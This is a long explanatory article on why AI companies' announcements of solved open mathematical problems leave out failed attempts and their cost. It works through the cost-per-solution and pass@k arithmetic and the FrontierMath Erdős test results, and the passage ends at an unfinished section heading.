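# The cost of failed AI attempts at famous open problems, and why it is rarely reported

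## What is a failed attempt, and how is its cost measured?

An open problem is a precisely stated question that has no known solution. Mathematics and theoretical computer science have many, and AI companies use them to show what new models can do because an expert or a computer can check a proposed answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists three such demonstrations. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three-dimensional space, found with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. On 1 August, OpenAI published new results on ten problems.

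Announcements of this kind include the solution but seldom the number of other problems the model worked on or the money spent on failed runs. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made the same observation on his blog when OpenAI released its ten results. He found no information on how many problems had cost $2,000 each without being solved.

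The missing denominator is the number of problems tried, solved or not. An attempt is one run of an AI system on one problem, from the first prompt until the system submits a solution, gives up or reaches its budget. The budget is the most money, text or time the run may use. An attempt fails if it ends without a correct new solution. Suppose a company gives a model ten problems and five attempts at each, and the model solves two, once each. Its success rate is 20% by problems and 4% by attempts. Both figures are accurate, and a press release could use either. The cost per solution is the spending on all fifty attempts divided by two.

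What counts as one attempt is partly a matter of choice. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes a strategy called "best-of-n", in which a model generates several solutions, grades them and submits the strongest. A company that runs a hundred copies of a model in parallel can count the run as one successful attempt, or as one success and ninety-nine failures. The total cost is the same under either count, so cost per solution is harder to manipulate than a success rate.

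### Terence Tao's complaint

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has pressed the point since July 2025. That month, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. In a post that *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes, Tao imagined a human team whose leader changes the rules. The leader might allow days instead of hours per question, reword the questions, hand out textbooks and computers, let the six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader could also leave failures unreported, by submitting only the best of the six students' answers, or by withdrawing the team without anyone learning that it had taken part if no answer was satisfactory. With such changes, students who might miss a bronze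 medal under exam conditions could reliably win gold. Tao added that he would not comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* also replies that nearly any school pupil given most of those advantages would still score zero, so the details matter for ranking models against each other but much less for the broad conclusion. This is a good reply on the question of what AI systems can do. A correct disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that an AI system can produce one, however many attempts failed first. But somebody deciding whether to pay for an attempt at a different problem needs to know the odds of success, which can't be estimated from the successful proof alone.

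Tao's next post called for companies to report computing costs and failed attempts along with successes, since failures multiply the real price of each success, according to Data Party THU's *AI’s Shift from Gold Medals to Cost‑Effective Quantitative Success*, a summary from a Tsinghua University research centre. The summary also includes the pay of experts who stand by in case the system needs help, even if they never step in. Tao (2026) wrote in January that a person or company whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to announce it, and that such an announcement spreads less widely than news of a solution.

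The fullest statement is *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the written version of Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. It reduces the dispute over AI and mathematics to the claim that, at "some expense" and with "some level of human supervision", AI tools will accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. People who disagree about what AI can do often have different expenses, levels of supervision, tasks and success rates in mind. Tao argues that public evidence is little help in specifying these because most of it did not come from controlled conditions: "successes are announced and failures are not".

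Adamczewski and Bloom sort Tao's complaint into four shortcomings. The first is reporting bias, which hides the success rate. The second is the failure to report the number of attempts and the computing used, which hides the cost. The third is human scaffolding, the unknown amount of guidance from mathematicians who wrote the prompts and may have steered the search. The fourth is contamination, since part of an announced solution may already have been in the literature and so in the model's training data. They add a fifth, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Guidance and contamination also affect the accounting, because hours of expert guidance add to the cost and a solution copied from the literature does not count as a success.

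### How attempts fail

The simplest kind of failure is a run that ends with no answer. According to a Scientific American article on a test called First Proof, a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either reply that it is too hard or invent a nonsensical solution or citation. Developers therefore add other models that check its work and send it back to try again, and these systems tend to keep going. Adamczewski and Bloom's test allowed $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and every unsuccessful attempt by the strongest model used the full $300. Successful attempts can stop early, so failed attempts can cost more on average. Some runs also end because a server crashes. Adamczewski and Bloom left these out of their count of repeat attempts, which is a fair way to judge the model, but the tokens used before a crash still cost money.

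When an attempt produces a wrong proof, somebody has to read it. Mathematicians do not always sort proofs into right and wrong. First Proof gives AI systems research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. Harvard FAS reports that the referees graded each answer as flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. Tao counts the first two grades as passes. Counting the third as well would raise the success rate for the same set of answers.

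Two systems with equal success rates can differ widely in how many wrong proofs they submit. In 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether the two companies' models had submitted incorrect answers or no answer to the sixth Olympiad problem, which neither model had solved. Alexander Wei of OpenAI replied that its model "knew" it had no correct solution. That is a considerable advantage for a working mathematician, but a score of five out of six doesn't show it.

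Other attempts produce a correct proof that answers a slightly different question from the one intended. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The agent resolved nine statements, but several were parts or variants of the same problem, so they covered only seven problems, and only four of those were clear-cut. In a fifth, the answer depended on the definition of "density", a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set contains. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another. The question is still open under a third, although the website that tracks Erdős problems now marks it as solved.

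The agent got only partial results on the last two problems in that experiment. It settled two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other, so both remain open. A report on the experiment can therefore truthfully give the number of solutions as nine, seven, five or four, depending on what counts as a solution. A partial result may still be valuable. Mathematicians would often treat a proof that one conjecture implies a much more famous one as the definitive result on the first conjecture, but such a proof earns no credit under Adamczewski and Bloom's test.

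A solution can also be correct but not new. At one extreme, the model reproduces a proof that is already in print. Closer to the other, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, it recombines known techniques in a way that would pass for legitimate research if a person had done it. It can be hard to judge where a given proof lies between the two, and a recorded success may be reclassified as a failure after a later literature search. A rediscovery still has some value, since the person who asked the question presumably didn't know of the older paper, but it should be counted in a separate category.

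Some attempts stay undecided for a long time. Tao notes that the Erdős problems website has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves. A success rate that excluded these unverified proofs, or counted them as successes, would be wrong by an unknown amount.

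### The price of one attempt

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Input tokens are the text a model reads: the problem, any papers, the output of its software tools, and its own earlier notes each time it takes another turn. Output tokens are the text it writes, and they usually cost several times as much. They include the reasoning that the model produces before its answer, which companies largely hide from the user but charge for at the output price. For an attempt that uses several agents, which are copies of a model working with some independence, the calculation covers all of them:

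cost of an attempt = (all input tokens × input price) + (all output tokens × output price)

In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million output tokens, according to the website Live in the Future. Suppose that input cost $2 per million tokens, and that an attempt used four agents in parallel, each reading 5 million tokens and writing 2.5 million. The 20 million input tokens would cost $40 and the 10 million output tokens $140, for a total of $180. If the attempt ended with a written proof of 20,000 tokens, the proof would account for 28 cents of that. Nearly all the rest would pay for rereading and for reasoning that nobody outside the company will see. An outsider who estimated the cost of the attempt from the length of the published proof would be too low by a factor of more than 600.

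Extra models that check and criticise work quickly raise the cost of an attempt. One system in the First Proof test could consult a "council" of models from rival companies when it got stuck. It had the best score of the group, but the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that in some cases the overlapping models cost almost $1,000.

A cost calculated from token counts is wrong if the price per token is wrong, and Adamczewski and Bloom had to correct their own figures for this reason. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, when it had no public price, and used the price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real price turned out to be about twice as high, so attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had in fact spent between $545 and $572. Because they had kept the token counts, they could recompute every attempt at the right price, and they removed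 one solution from the score because it had cost $405. Dollar totals alone would not have allowed a precise correction. Recomputing could not change how the model had paced its work, because the software had shown it the wrong remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left.

### Other units of cost

The public price per token, or API price, is what a company charges outside developers to use its models in their own programs. It is the most convenient unit because anyone can look it up. Companies and users also describe cost in other ways, and the figures do not convert easily into one another.

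| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| API price | The public charge for the tokens used | The company's profit or loss on each token; any model not yet on sale |
| Running cost | What the company itself spends to run the model | Little, but outsiders rarely see the figure |
| Subscription hours | Time spent with a product that has a flat monthly fee | The tokens used, which can vary enormously from hour to hour |
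| Chip-hours | Number of processors multiplied by hours of use | The type of chip and the price of its time |
| Energy | Electricity used | The chips and the building |

Subscription hours are the most misleading of these for counting failures. A flat fee does not rise when an attempt fails, so failures appear free to the subscriber, up to the company's usage limit. Energy is misleading because it leaves out the up-front cost of the data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that cost at $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, and yearly operating expenses at $0.9 billion. Even if electricity made up all of those operating expenses, a year's supply would cost less than 3% of the up-front cost. A claim that a proof took a few dollars' worth of electricity may therefore be true and still omit most of the expense.

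None of the five units normally includes training, the long and expensive process that produces the model. Leaving it out is reasonable when a company trains one model for all its users, because a failed attempt adds nothing to that expense. It is less reasonable when a company trains a model for a particular task. For the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind trained its model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. A token count doesn't include the work of assembling the collection and writing the hints.

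### The cost of checking

Checking a proof takes skilled people, who are in short supply. AI has brought the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", Tao said, according to The Decoder, and the bottleneck is now verifying them. For its second round, First Proof recruited thirty expert referees to judge 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, or 78 to 117 reviews in total. Tao puts the computing costs in that round at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. If each review took one day, at an assumed $500 a day, checking a submission would cost $1,000 to $1,500, more than most of the computing. Journals do not pay referees for this work, so it rarely appears in anyone's accounts.

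A wrong proof can take longer to check than a right one. In an article on Tao's views, OpenAI warns of AI arguments that look polished but hide the weak step. A human author tends to slow down and apologise around the hard part, and Tao points out that readers can use this roughness to see where to look. Model-written proofs often lack it. So some of the work created by a failed attempt falls on people who had no say in whether to make it.

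Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, changes this. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a program called Comparator confirms that each submission proves exactly the statement they set, then runs the whole proof again through Lean's core. It rejects a proof that assumes its own conclusion or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial. Rejecting a wrong proof costs almost nothing, and no referee has to read it. The checker also merges two kinds of failure into one, because a system that has only wrong proofs carries on until its budget runs out, and the record shows no accepted solution.

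Using Lean shifts some of the expense to checking the problem statement, because an expert must still confirm that the Lean version means what the original problem meant. Bloom reviewed 18 machine-written statements to check this. The attempt itself can also become more expensive. A model may find a correct argument that relies on standard results missing from Lean's library, and it must then rebuild those results, sometimes at greater cost than the argument. If the money runs out before it finishes, a correct argument is recorded as a failure, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether the proof is new.

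Translation into Lean is getting easier, though. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) relays a June 2026 post about a number theory project that Tao helps run. A few weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had taken weeks to claim and complete the kind of Lean task that AI was now finishing within hours.

### Why a cost needs a date and a model name

Prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen so fast that an undated cost means little. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On mathematics it fell 16- to 19-fold a year. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches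 a given score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In their most striking example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared posted prices across 3,208 models and found that they roughly halved in a year after adjusting for quality. That is far slower than Epoch AI's figure, partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model at each score while Zhu followed the whole market. Zhu also found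 that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

Zhu's last finding matters most for attempts at open problems, where people generally use the newest model and run it for a long time. If Epoch AI's 13-fold rate applied to these attempts, work that cost $300 in August 2026 would cost about $23 in August 2027. But a company working on a harder problem in August 2027 might well spend $300 again, on a newer model and far more tokens. Comparing the two bills requires the date, the model's name and, ideally, the token counts for each.

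## How do failures change the cost of a solution?

To support his call for companies to report failures, Tao gave the example of an AI tool that uses $1,000 of computing on each attempt at an Olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20% of the time. If the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, a solution costs $5,000 on average. A company that reported only its successful attempts would put the cost at $1,000.

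The general rule takes one step to derive. Let c be the average cost of an attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and N the average number of attempts up to the first success. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start with N more attempts to expect. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and

cost per solution = c / p

Individual bills vary widely around this average. Their standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is c√(1 − p)/p. In Tao's example that is about $4,470, nearly as much as the average. One user in five pays only $1,000, while about one in nine spends $10,000 on ten attempts without finding a solution. The total bill for a single solved problem, even with every failure included, is therefore weak evidence of what the next solution will cost.

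Tao gave two reasons why the true figure could be higher than $5,000. First, proofs must be checked, and if a referee charges $1,000 to read the proof from each attempt, the cost per solution doubles to $10,000. Second, failures may be correlated. A model that lacks the necessary idea on its first attempt will probably lack it on the tenth, so it may never produce the success that the formula predicts.

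### When successful attempts stop early

Because failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, it helps to average the two separately. Let s be the average cost of a success and f the average cost of a failure. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so

cost per solution = s + f(1 − p)/p

The average cost per solution is c/p, where c is the average cost of all attempts, including failed ones, and p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The usual mistake is to treat s, the cost of a successful attempt, as the cost of a solution.

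*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a budget of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, and these successful attempts cost an average of $10 each. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50, the cost per solution including failures would be $10 + $50 × 345/147, or about $127, nearly thirteen times the reported average.

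When successes are rare, most of the cost per solution comes from failed attempts. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. If the other 66 attempts are each counted at the $300 budget, the cost per solution is about $10,100, and the two successful attempts account for only 2% of the spending.

Failures can account for much of the cost even when a model solves nearly every task. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an inexpensive model on 2,012 proof tasks, none of them famous open problems, and it eventually proved 94% of them. The work cost $307 at public token prices. Of this, 58% paid for the runs that produced proofs, 15% for earlier failures on tasks that the model later solved, and 27% for the 116 tasks it never solved. The effect of failures on cost depended on difficulty. The full cost per solution was 1.1 times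 the cost of a successful run on one set of program-checking tasks, and 5.3 times on a set of 24 recent competition problems.

Adding up the cost of each solved problem from its first attempt would include the 15% but miss the 27%. For open problems, the missing part can be nearly all of the cost.

Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an attempt has an 80% chance of solving a problem for $1, a 10% chance of solving it for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after $100. Successful attempts cost $12 on average, but the cost per solution is about $23. If the user starts two attempts together and cancels both as soon as one succeeds, successful pairs cost $8 on average and the cost per solution drops to about $10, because the second attempt will often find the $1 solution when the first does not.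 The model and the problem are the same in both cases, so the cost per solution also depends on how the user organises the attempts.

Moalla and colleagues could compare their proof-searching system, h1, with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus only on the cost of successful searches, because *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) did not report the cost of unsuccessful ones.

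### Two situations with the same success rate

So far p has been the chance of success on one problem. Test results are usually averages over many problems, and very different situations can produce the same average. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 problems, at $300 an attempt, and solves five. It might have a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt, or it might always solve those five and never the other 95. Either way, the success rate is 5% and the cost per solution is $6,000.

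The difference appears when somebody pays for more attempts. If every problem has a 5% chance of being solved per attempt, ten more attempts at each unsolved problem give it a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance. The model would then solve about 38 of the 95, and each new solution would still cost $6,000 on average. If the model can't solve any of the 95, ten more attempts at each would cost $285,000 and produce no solutions.

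Rerunning the successes is a cheap way to tell the two apart. A second attempt at each of the five solved problems costs at most $1,500. A model that can always solve them will do so again, whereas one with a 5% chance on each will most likely fail on all five. Adamczewski and Bloom got mixed results when they made repeat attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in one of three.

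Difficulty usually varies from problem to problem. The middle column below shows what happens if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, so the average is again 5%.

| Attempts at each problem | Solved if every problem has a 5% chance | Solved if chances range evenly from 0% to 10% | Solved if 5% are certain and the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 5% |
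| 100 | 99.4% | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 5% |

The first two columns are hard to tell apart after ten attempts. After a hundred, the model has still not solved 0.6% of problems in one column and 10% in the other. By then it has solved the easy problems, and further spending goes to those it is least likely to solve. Each new solution therefore costs more than the last, and a forecast based on the average success rate will be too optimistic.

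### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Researchers report the effect of repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average across the problems.

The true p is unknown, so pass@k has to be estimated from recorded attempts. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but this gives answers that are too low on average. With a true chance of 5% and ten recorded attempts, for instance, the method estimates pass@10 at 28% on average, when the true value is 40%. The standard estimator avoids this bias. If m of n recorded attempts succeeded,

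pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in sixteen attempts, 364 of the 560 possible groups of three contain none, so pass@3 is 35%. The estimator works only if there are at least k attempts at each problem. For larger k, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, researchers have to extrapolate.

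*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows why extrapolation requires care. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, that chance often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, so every doubling of attempts removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures. The paper traces this to a small share of problems with very low chances of success, and confirms the pattern with small language models on 128 competition problems. How much repeated attempts help in the long run therefore depends on the hardest problems, which a short test measures least accurately. Twenty attempts at a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will nearly always all fail, just as they would if the problem were impossible.

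Recent results on open problems show the same slowing. Moalla and colleagues averaged the published results of AlphaProof Nexus's basic version on six Erdős problems. Its success rate was 36% with one attempt, 63% with three and 82% with ten. If all six problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have reached 99%. The success rate of their own system rose from 69% to 83% and stopped there, because it solved five of the problems at least once but all sixteen attempts at the sixth ended in software timeouts. These rates do not apply to a randomly chosen Erdős problem, because the six come from the nine that AlphaProof Nexus solved out of 353 formal statements.

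A larger budget can pay for one longer attempt or several separate ones. On the five problems it could solve, h1 reached an 82.5% success rate with single long attempts, at an average of $138 each, including failures. Reaching the same rate with groups of three attempts cost $202. A long attempt keeps its partial results and record of dead ends, which a new attempt lacks. With a large enough budget, however, repeated attempts achieved the highest success rates.

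A pass@k figure also leaves out two expenses. The first is computing, because attempts have no standard size. Moalla and colleagues note that one attempt by the system Goedel-Architect allows up to sixteen revisions of its proof plan, and one by AxProverBase allows fifty rounds of work, yet both results are published as pass@1. The second is finding the correct answer among the k attempts, which is easy only if the proofs are in Lean.

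### What a run of failures shows

If n attempts at a problem all fail, the chance of success may be zero, or it may be small and the attempts unlucky. With a true chance of p, n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves an upper bound:

highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three failures, the bound is 63%. A model that solves a problem more often than not could easily fail three times in a row, so we learn very little from three failures. For 100 failures, the bound is 2.95%. When the number of failures n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

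The bound on p also sets a minimum for the expected cost per solution. After 100 failures at $300 each, that minimum is about $10,000, a third of the $30,000 already spent. The expected cost has no maximum, since p may be zero.

Such a bound holds only for the model and software that produced the failures. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 eleven times on a known theorem about groups, and spent $6,000 and 255 hours without finding a proof. Eleven failures put the chance of success per attempt below 24%. h1 then proved the theorem with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

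Pooling failures across problems gives a tighter limit on the chance of success, but the limit is easy to misread. Adamczewski and Bloom counted 172 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra on 56 conjectures that it never resolved. Taken as one series, these failures limit the average chance of success per attempt to 1.7%. But each conjecture had only about three attempts, so the chance on any particular one could still be as high as 63%. The 1.7% is also too low an estimate for the whole test, because the 56 conjectures exclude those the model resolved.

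### How the budget and the choice of problems set the rate

A success rate depends on the model, the budget and the list of problems. Adamczewski found that the share of sequence conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that pattern held, raising the budget from $50 to $500 would lift Claude Opus 4.8 from 30% to about 40%, or 49 more solutions. The 296 conjectures still unsolved would each use another $450, so the additional solutions would cost an average of more than $2,700 each, compared with $127 for the first 147.

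A system with a higher success rate can therefore cost much more per solution. *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares a multi-model agent with a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro on nine of the First Proof problems. The agent solved six at about $350 per problem attempted, and the single query solved four at about $12. Including the failed attempts, each solution cost about $525 with the agent and $27 with the single query. Someone who needs one of the two extra proofs may still prefer the agent.

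The choice of problems can matter more than the budget. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the sequence conjectures at $50 each, and none of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures at $300 each. Google DeepMind's team had used a model to pick sequence conjectures that seemed suited to automated proof, and had excluded famous problems. Bloom chose the Erdős conjectures for their difficulty and interest.

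A success rate means little when a test includes many impossible or trivial problems. If a model solves ten problems out of 100, adding 100 impossible problems lowers its rate to 5%, while adding 100 trivial ones instead raises it to 55%, though the model is the same. Some real tests include impossible problems. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, another Epoch AI test, models must find mathematical objects that may not exist, and the organisers estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A model that scores 30% could therefore have solved anywhere from a third to a half of the solvable problems. Tests in Lean reduce this risk by letting the model prove that a conjecture is false.

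Trivial problems usually get into lists of open problems by accident, when the formal statement of a hard problem contains a mistake. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements listed as open and found several that it could disprove quickly because they did not express the intended conjecture. One omitted a hypothesis from the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about the shape of spaces. Anyone counting every verified proof would have recorded its disproof as a major success.

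The problems on the list also have to be open and distinct. One project screened 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers found in the existing literature and nobody had checked that all 700 were open. Three of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures propose different values, 5, 6 and 7, for the same number, the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so a single argument could add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

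## What do studies that count every attempt find?

Few research teams have fixed a list of problems in advance and reported the outcome of every attempt. The most complete count is FrontierMath Erdős, the test by Adamczewski and Bloom that supplied several of the examples above. Other teams have counted their failures on hundreds of problems but published only part of the cost.

### FrontierMath Erdős

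Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. When the test came out on 1 September 2026, the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 65 of the unsolved ones, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and chose only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He roughly estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. The list reflects his taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new idea about such sets might settle several problems.

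Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It worked in a sealed environment with Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. It could delegate work to subagents, keep notes and check its remaining budget, but it had no internet access or human help. A proof or disproof counted if Comparator, the Lean checker, accepted it.

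Five models made 340 attempts, two of which succeeded. Both successes were by a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It spent $218 disproving a conjecture about infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable and $247 proving one about the prime factors of sums. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved nothing. Their 272 failed attempts may have cost as much as $81,600, at up to $300 each.

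The scores alone are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four. A model with the same 3% average chance of solving each conjecture would score zero out of 68 about one time in eight. Later repeat attempts are stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved those two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, for less than $300 each time, while the other models failed in all eight of theirs.

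### What the two solutions cost

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a 3% success rate. The actual cost was higher because the pricing error described earlier allowed failed runs to cost $545 to $572.

The error had little effect on the score. A run that failed with $550 would almost certainly have failed with $300, so only the successes needed checking. Adamczewski and Bloom removed one of them, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. The error had a larger effect on the reported spending. The published figure of roughly $20,000 corresponds to 68 attempts at the intended $300, but 65 failures at $545 to $572 each, plus three successes, come to between $36,000 and $38,000.

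Either budget gives a usable cost per solution, as long as the spending and the solutions both come from that budget. Under the intended budget, about $20,300 paid for two solutions, or $10,100 each. Under the actual budget, about $37,000 paid for three, or a little over $12,000 each. Dividing $37,000 by two would overstate the cost per solution, because that spending produced three solutions.

Two successes are also too few to estimate the cost per solution precisely. If Bloom's list is treated as a sample of problems of this standard, two successes in 68 are consistent with an average success rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 9%, by the same 5% convention as before. The cost per solution could then be anywhere from $3,300 to $57,000. Most of that uncertainty is about other problems, since the repeat attempts suggest that a second run on this list would solve the same two conjectures.

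### The extra attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra make further attempts at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and various changes to the software. They present these attempts as a record of what happened, not as a benchmark score. Counting every attempt, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures, three of them in the further attempts. One of those three was problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18, and called "perhaps my first serious problem".

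| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of all successes | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $1,789 | $405 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $953 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $844 | $154 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | $617 |
| Total | 14 of 20 | $4,566 | $1,586 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The successful ones account for about 2% of that, and the cheapest success on each problem for 0.7%. Most of the rest went on conjectures the model never solved. It made 172 completed attempts at 56 of them and one at each of the other seven, which brings the total to 199 attempts.

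A company with the same results could have described them in several ways, all of them accurate:

| What the report includes | Attempts | Success rate by attempts | Spending | Spending per solved conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest success on each solved conjecture | 5 | 100% | $1,586 | $317 |
| Every success | 14 | 100% | $4,566 | $913 |
| Every attempt at the solved conjectures | 20 | 70% | Not published | Not published |
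| Every attempt | 199 | 7% | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

The cost of a solution differs by a factor of about 139 between the top and bottom rows. The third row is the most misleading because it includes some failures, and a reader who saw six failures next to fourteen successes might well conclude that the report was complete.

Further spending solved more problems, but at a much higher cost per solution. The original run, which actually cost about $37,000, solved problems 1, 74 and 126. The remaining $183,000 or so added only problems 548 and 571, at more than $90,000 each. The attempts were too unsystematic to properly estimate how results grow with spending, and some of the money went on conjectures the model had already solved. Even so, $10,000 would probably not have been enough to find the next solution.

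Solving the same problem more than once had some value. The four proofs of problem 126 use three distinct arguments, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's preliminary reading. The problem asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. Erdős and Turán had shown that this count grows at least as fast as log n. The three arguments raise that lower bound to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). Someone who stopped at the first proof might have missed the strongest result.

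### Six out of six and one out of three

GPT-6 Astra seems able to solve Problem 74 reliably. It succeeded in all six attempts, which suggests that its chance of success is at least 61%. The price per attempt ranged from $47 to $271.

The results for Problems 548 and 571 are much harder to interpret. One success in three attempts is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 2% to 86%. These two problems also attract attention only because an attempt succeeded. Across all 58 conjectures, including the 56 with no successes, the model succeeded in two of 178 attempts.

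At least two explanations fit those numbers. The model may have roughly a one-in-three chance on problems 548 and 571 and almost none on the other 56, in which case further attempts at the 56 would be wasted. Or all 58 conjectures may be about equally hard, with a 1.1% chance of success per attempt, and the model happened to solve these two. In that case, another solution would take about 90 more attempts on average and cost around $100,000, since a failed attempt in this series cost nearly $1,200.

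Five more attempts at each of the two solved problems would give strong evidence about whether the chance of success per attempt is one in three or 1.1%. The probability of at least one success in the ten attempts is 98% at the higher rate and only about 11% at the lower. The attempts would cost about $12,000, a small amount compared with what Epoch AI had already spent.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the results page of Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. At least twelve of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in the September report were therefore solved within two months. The failures on those twelve are evidence about one model at a given budget, but little evidence of how hard the problems are for a stronger system.

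The extra work of writing everything in Lean may also explain some failures. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, the OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### Nine out of 353

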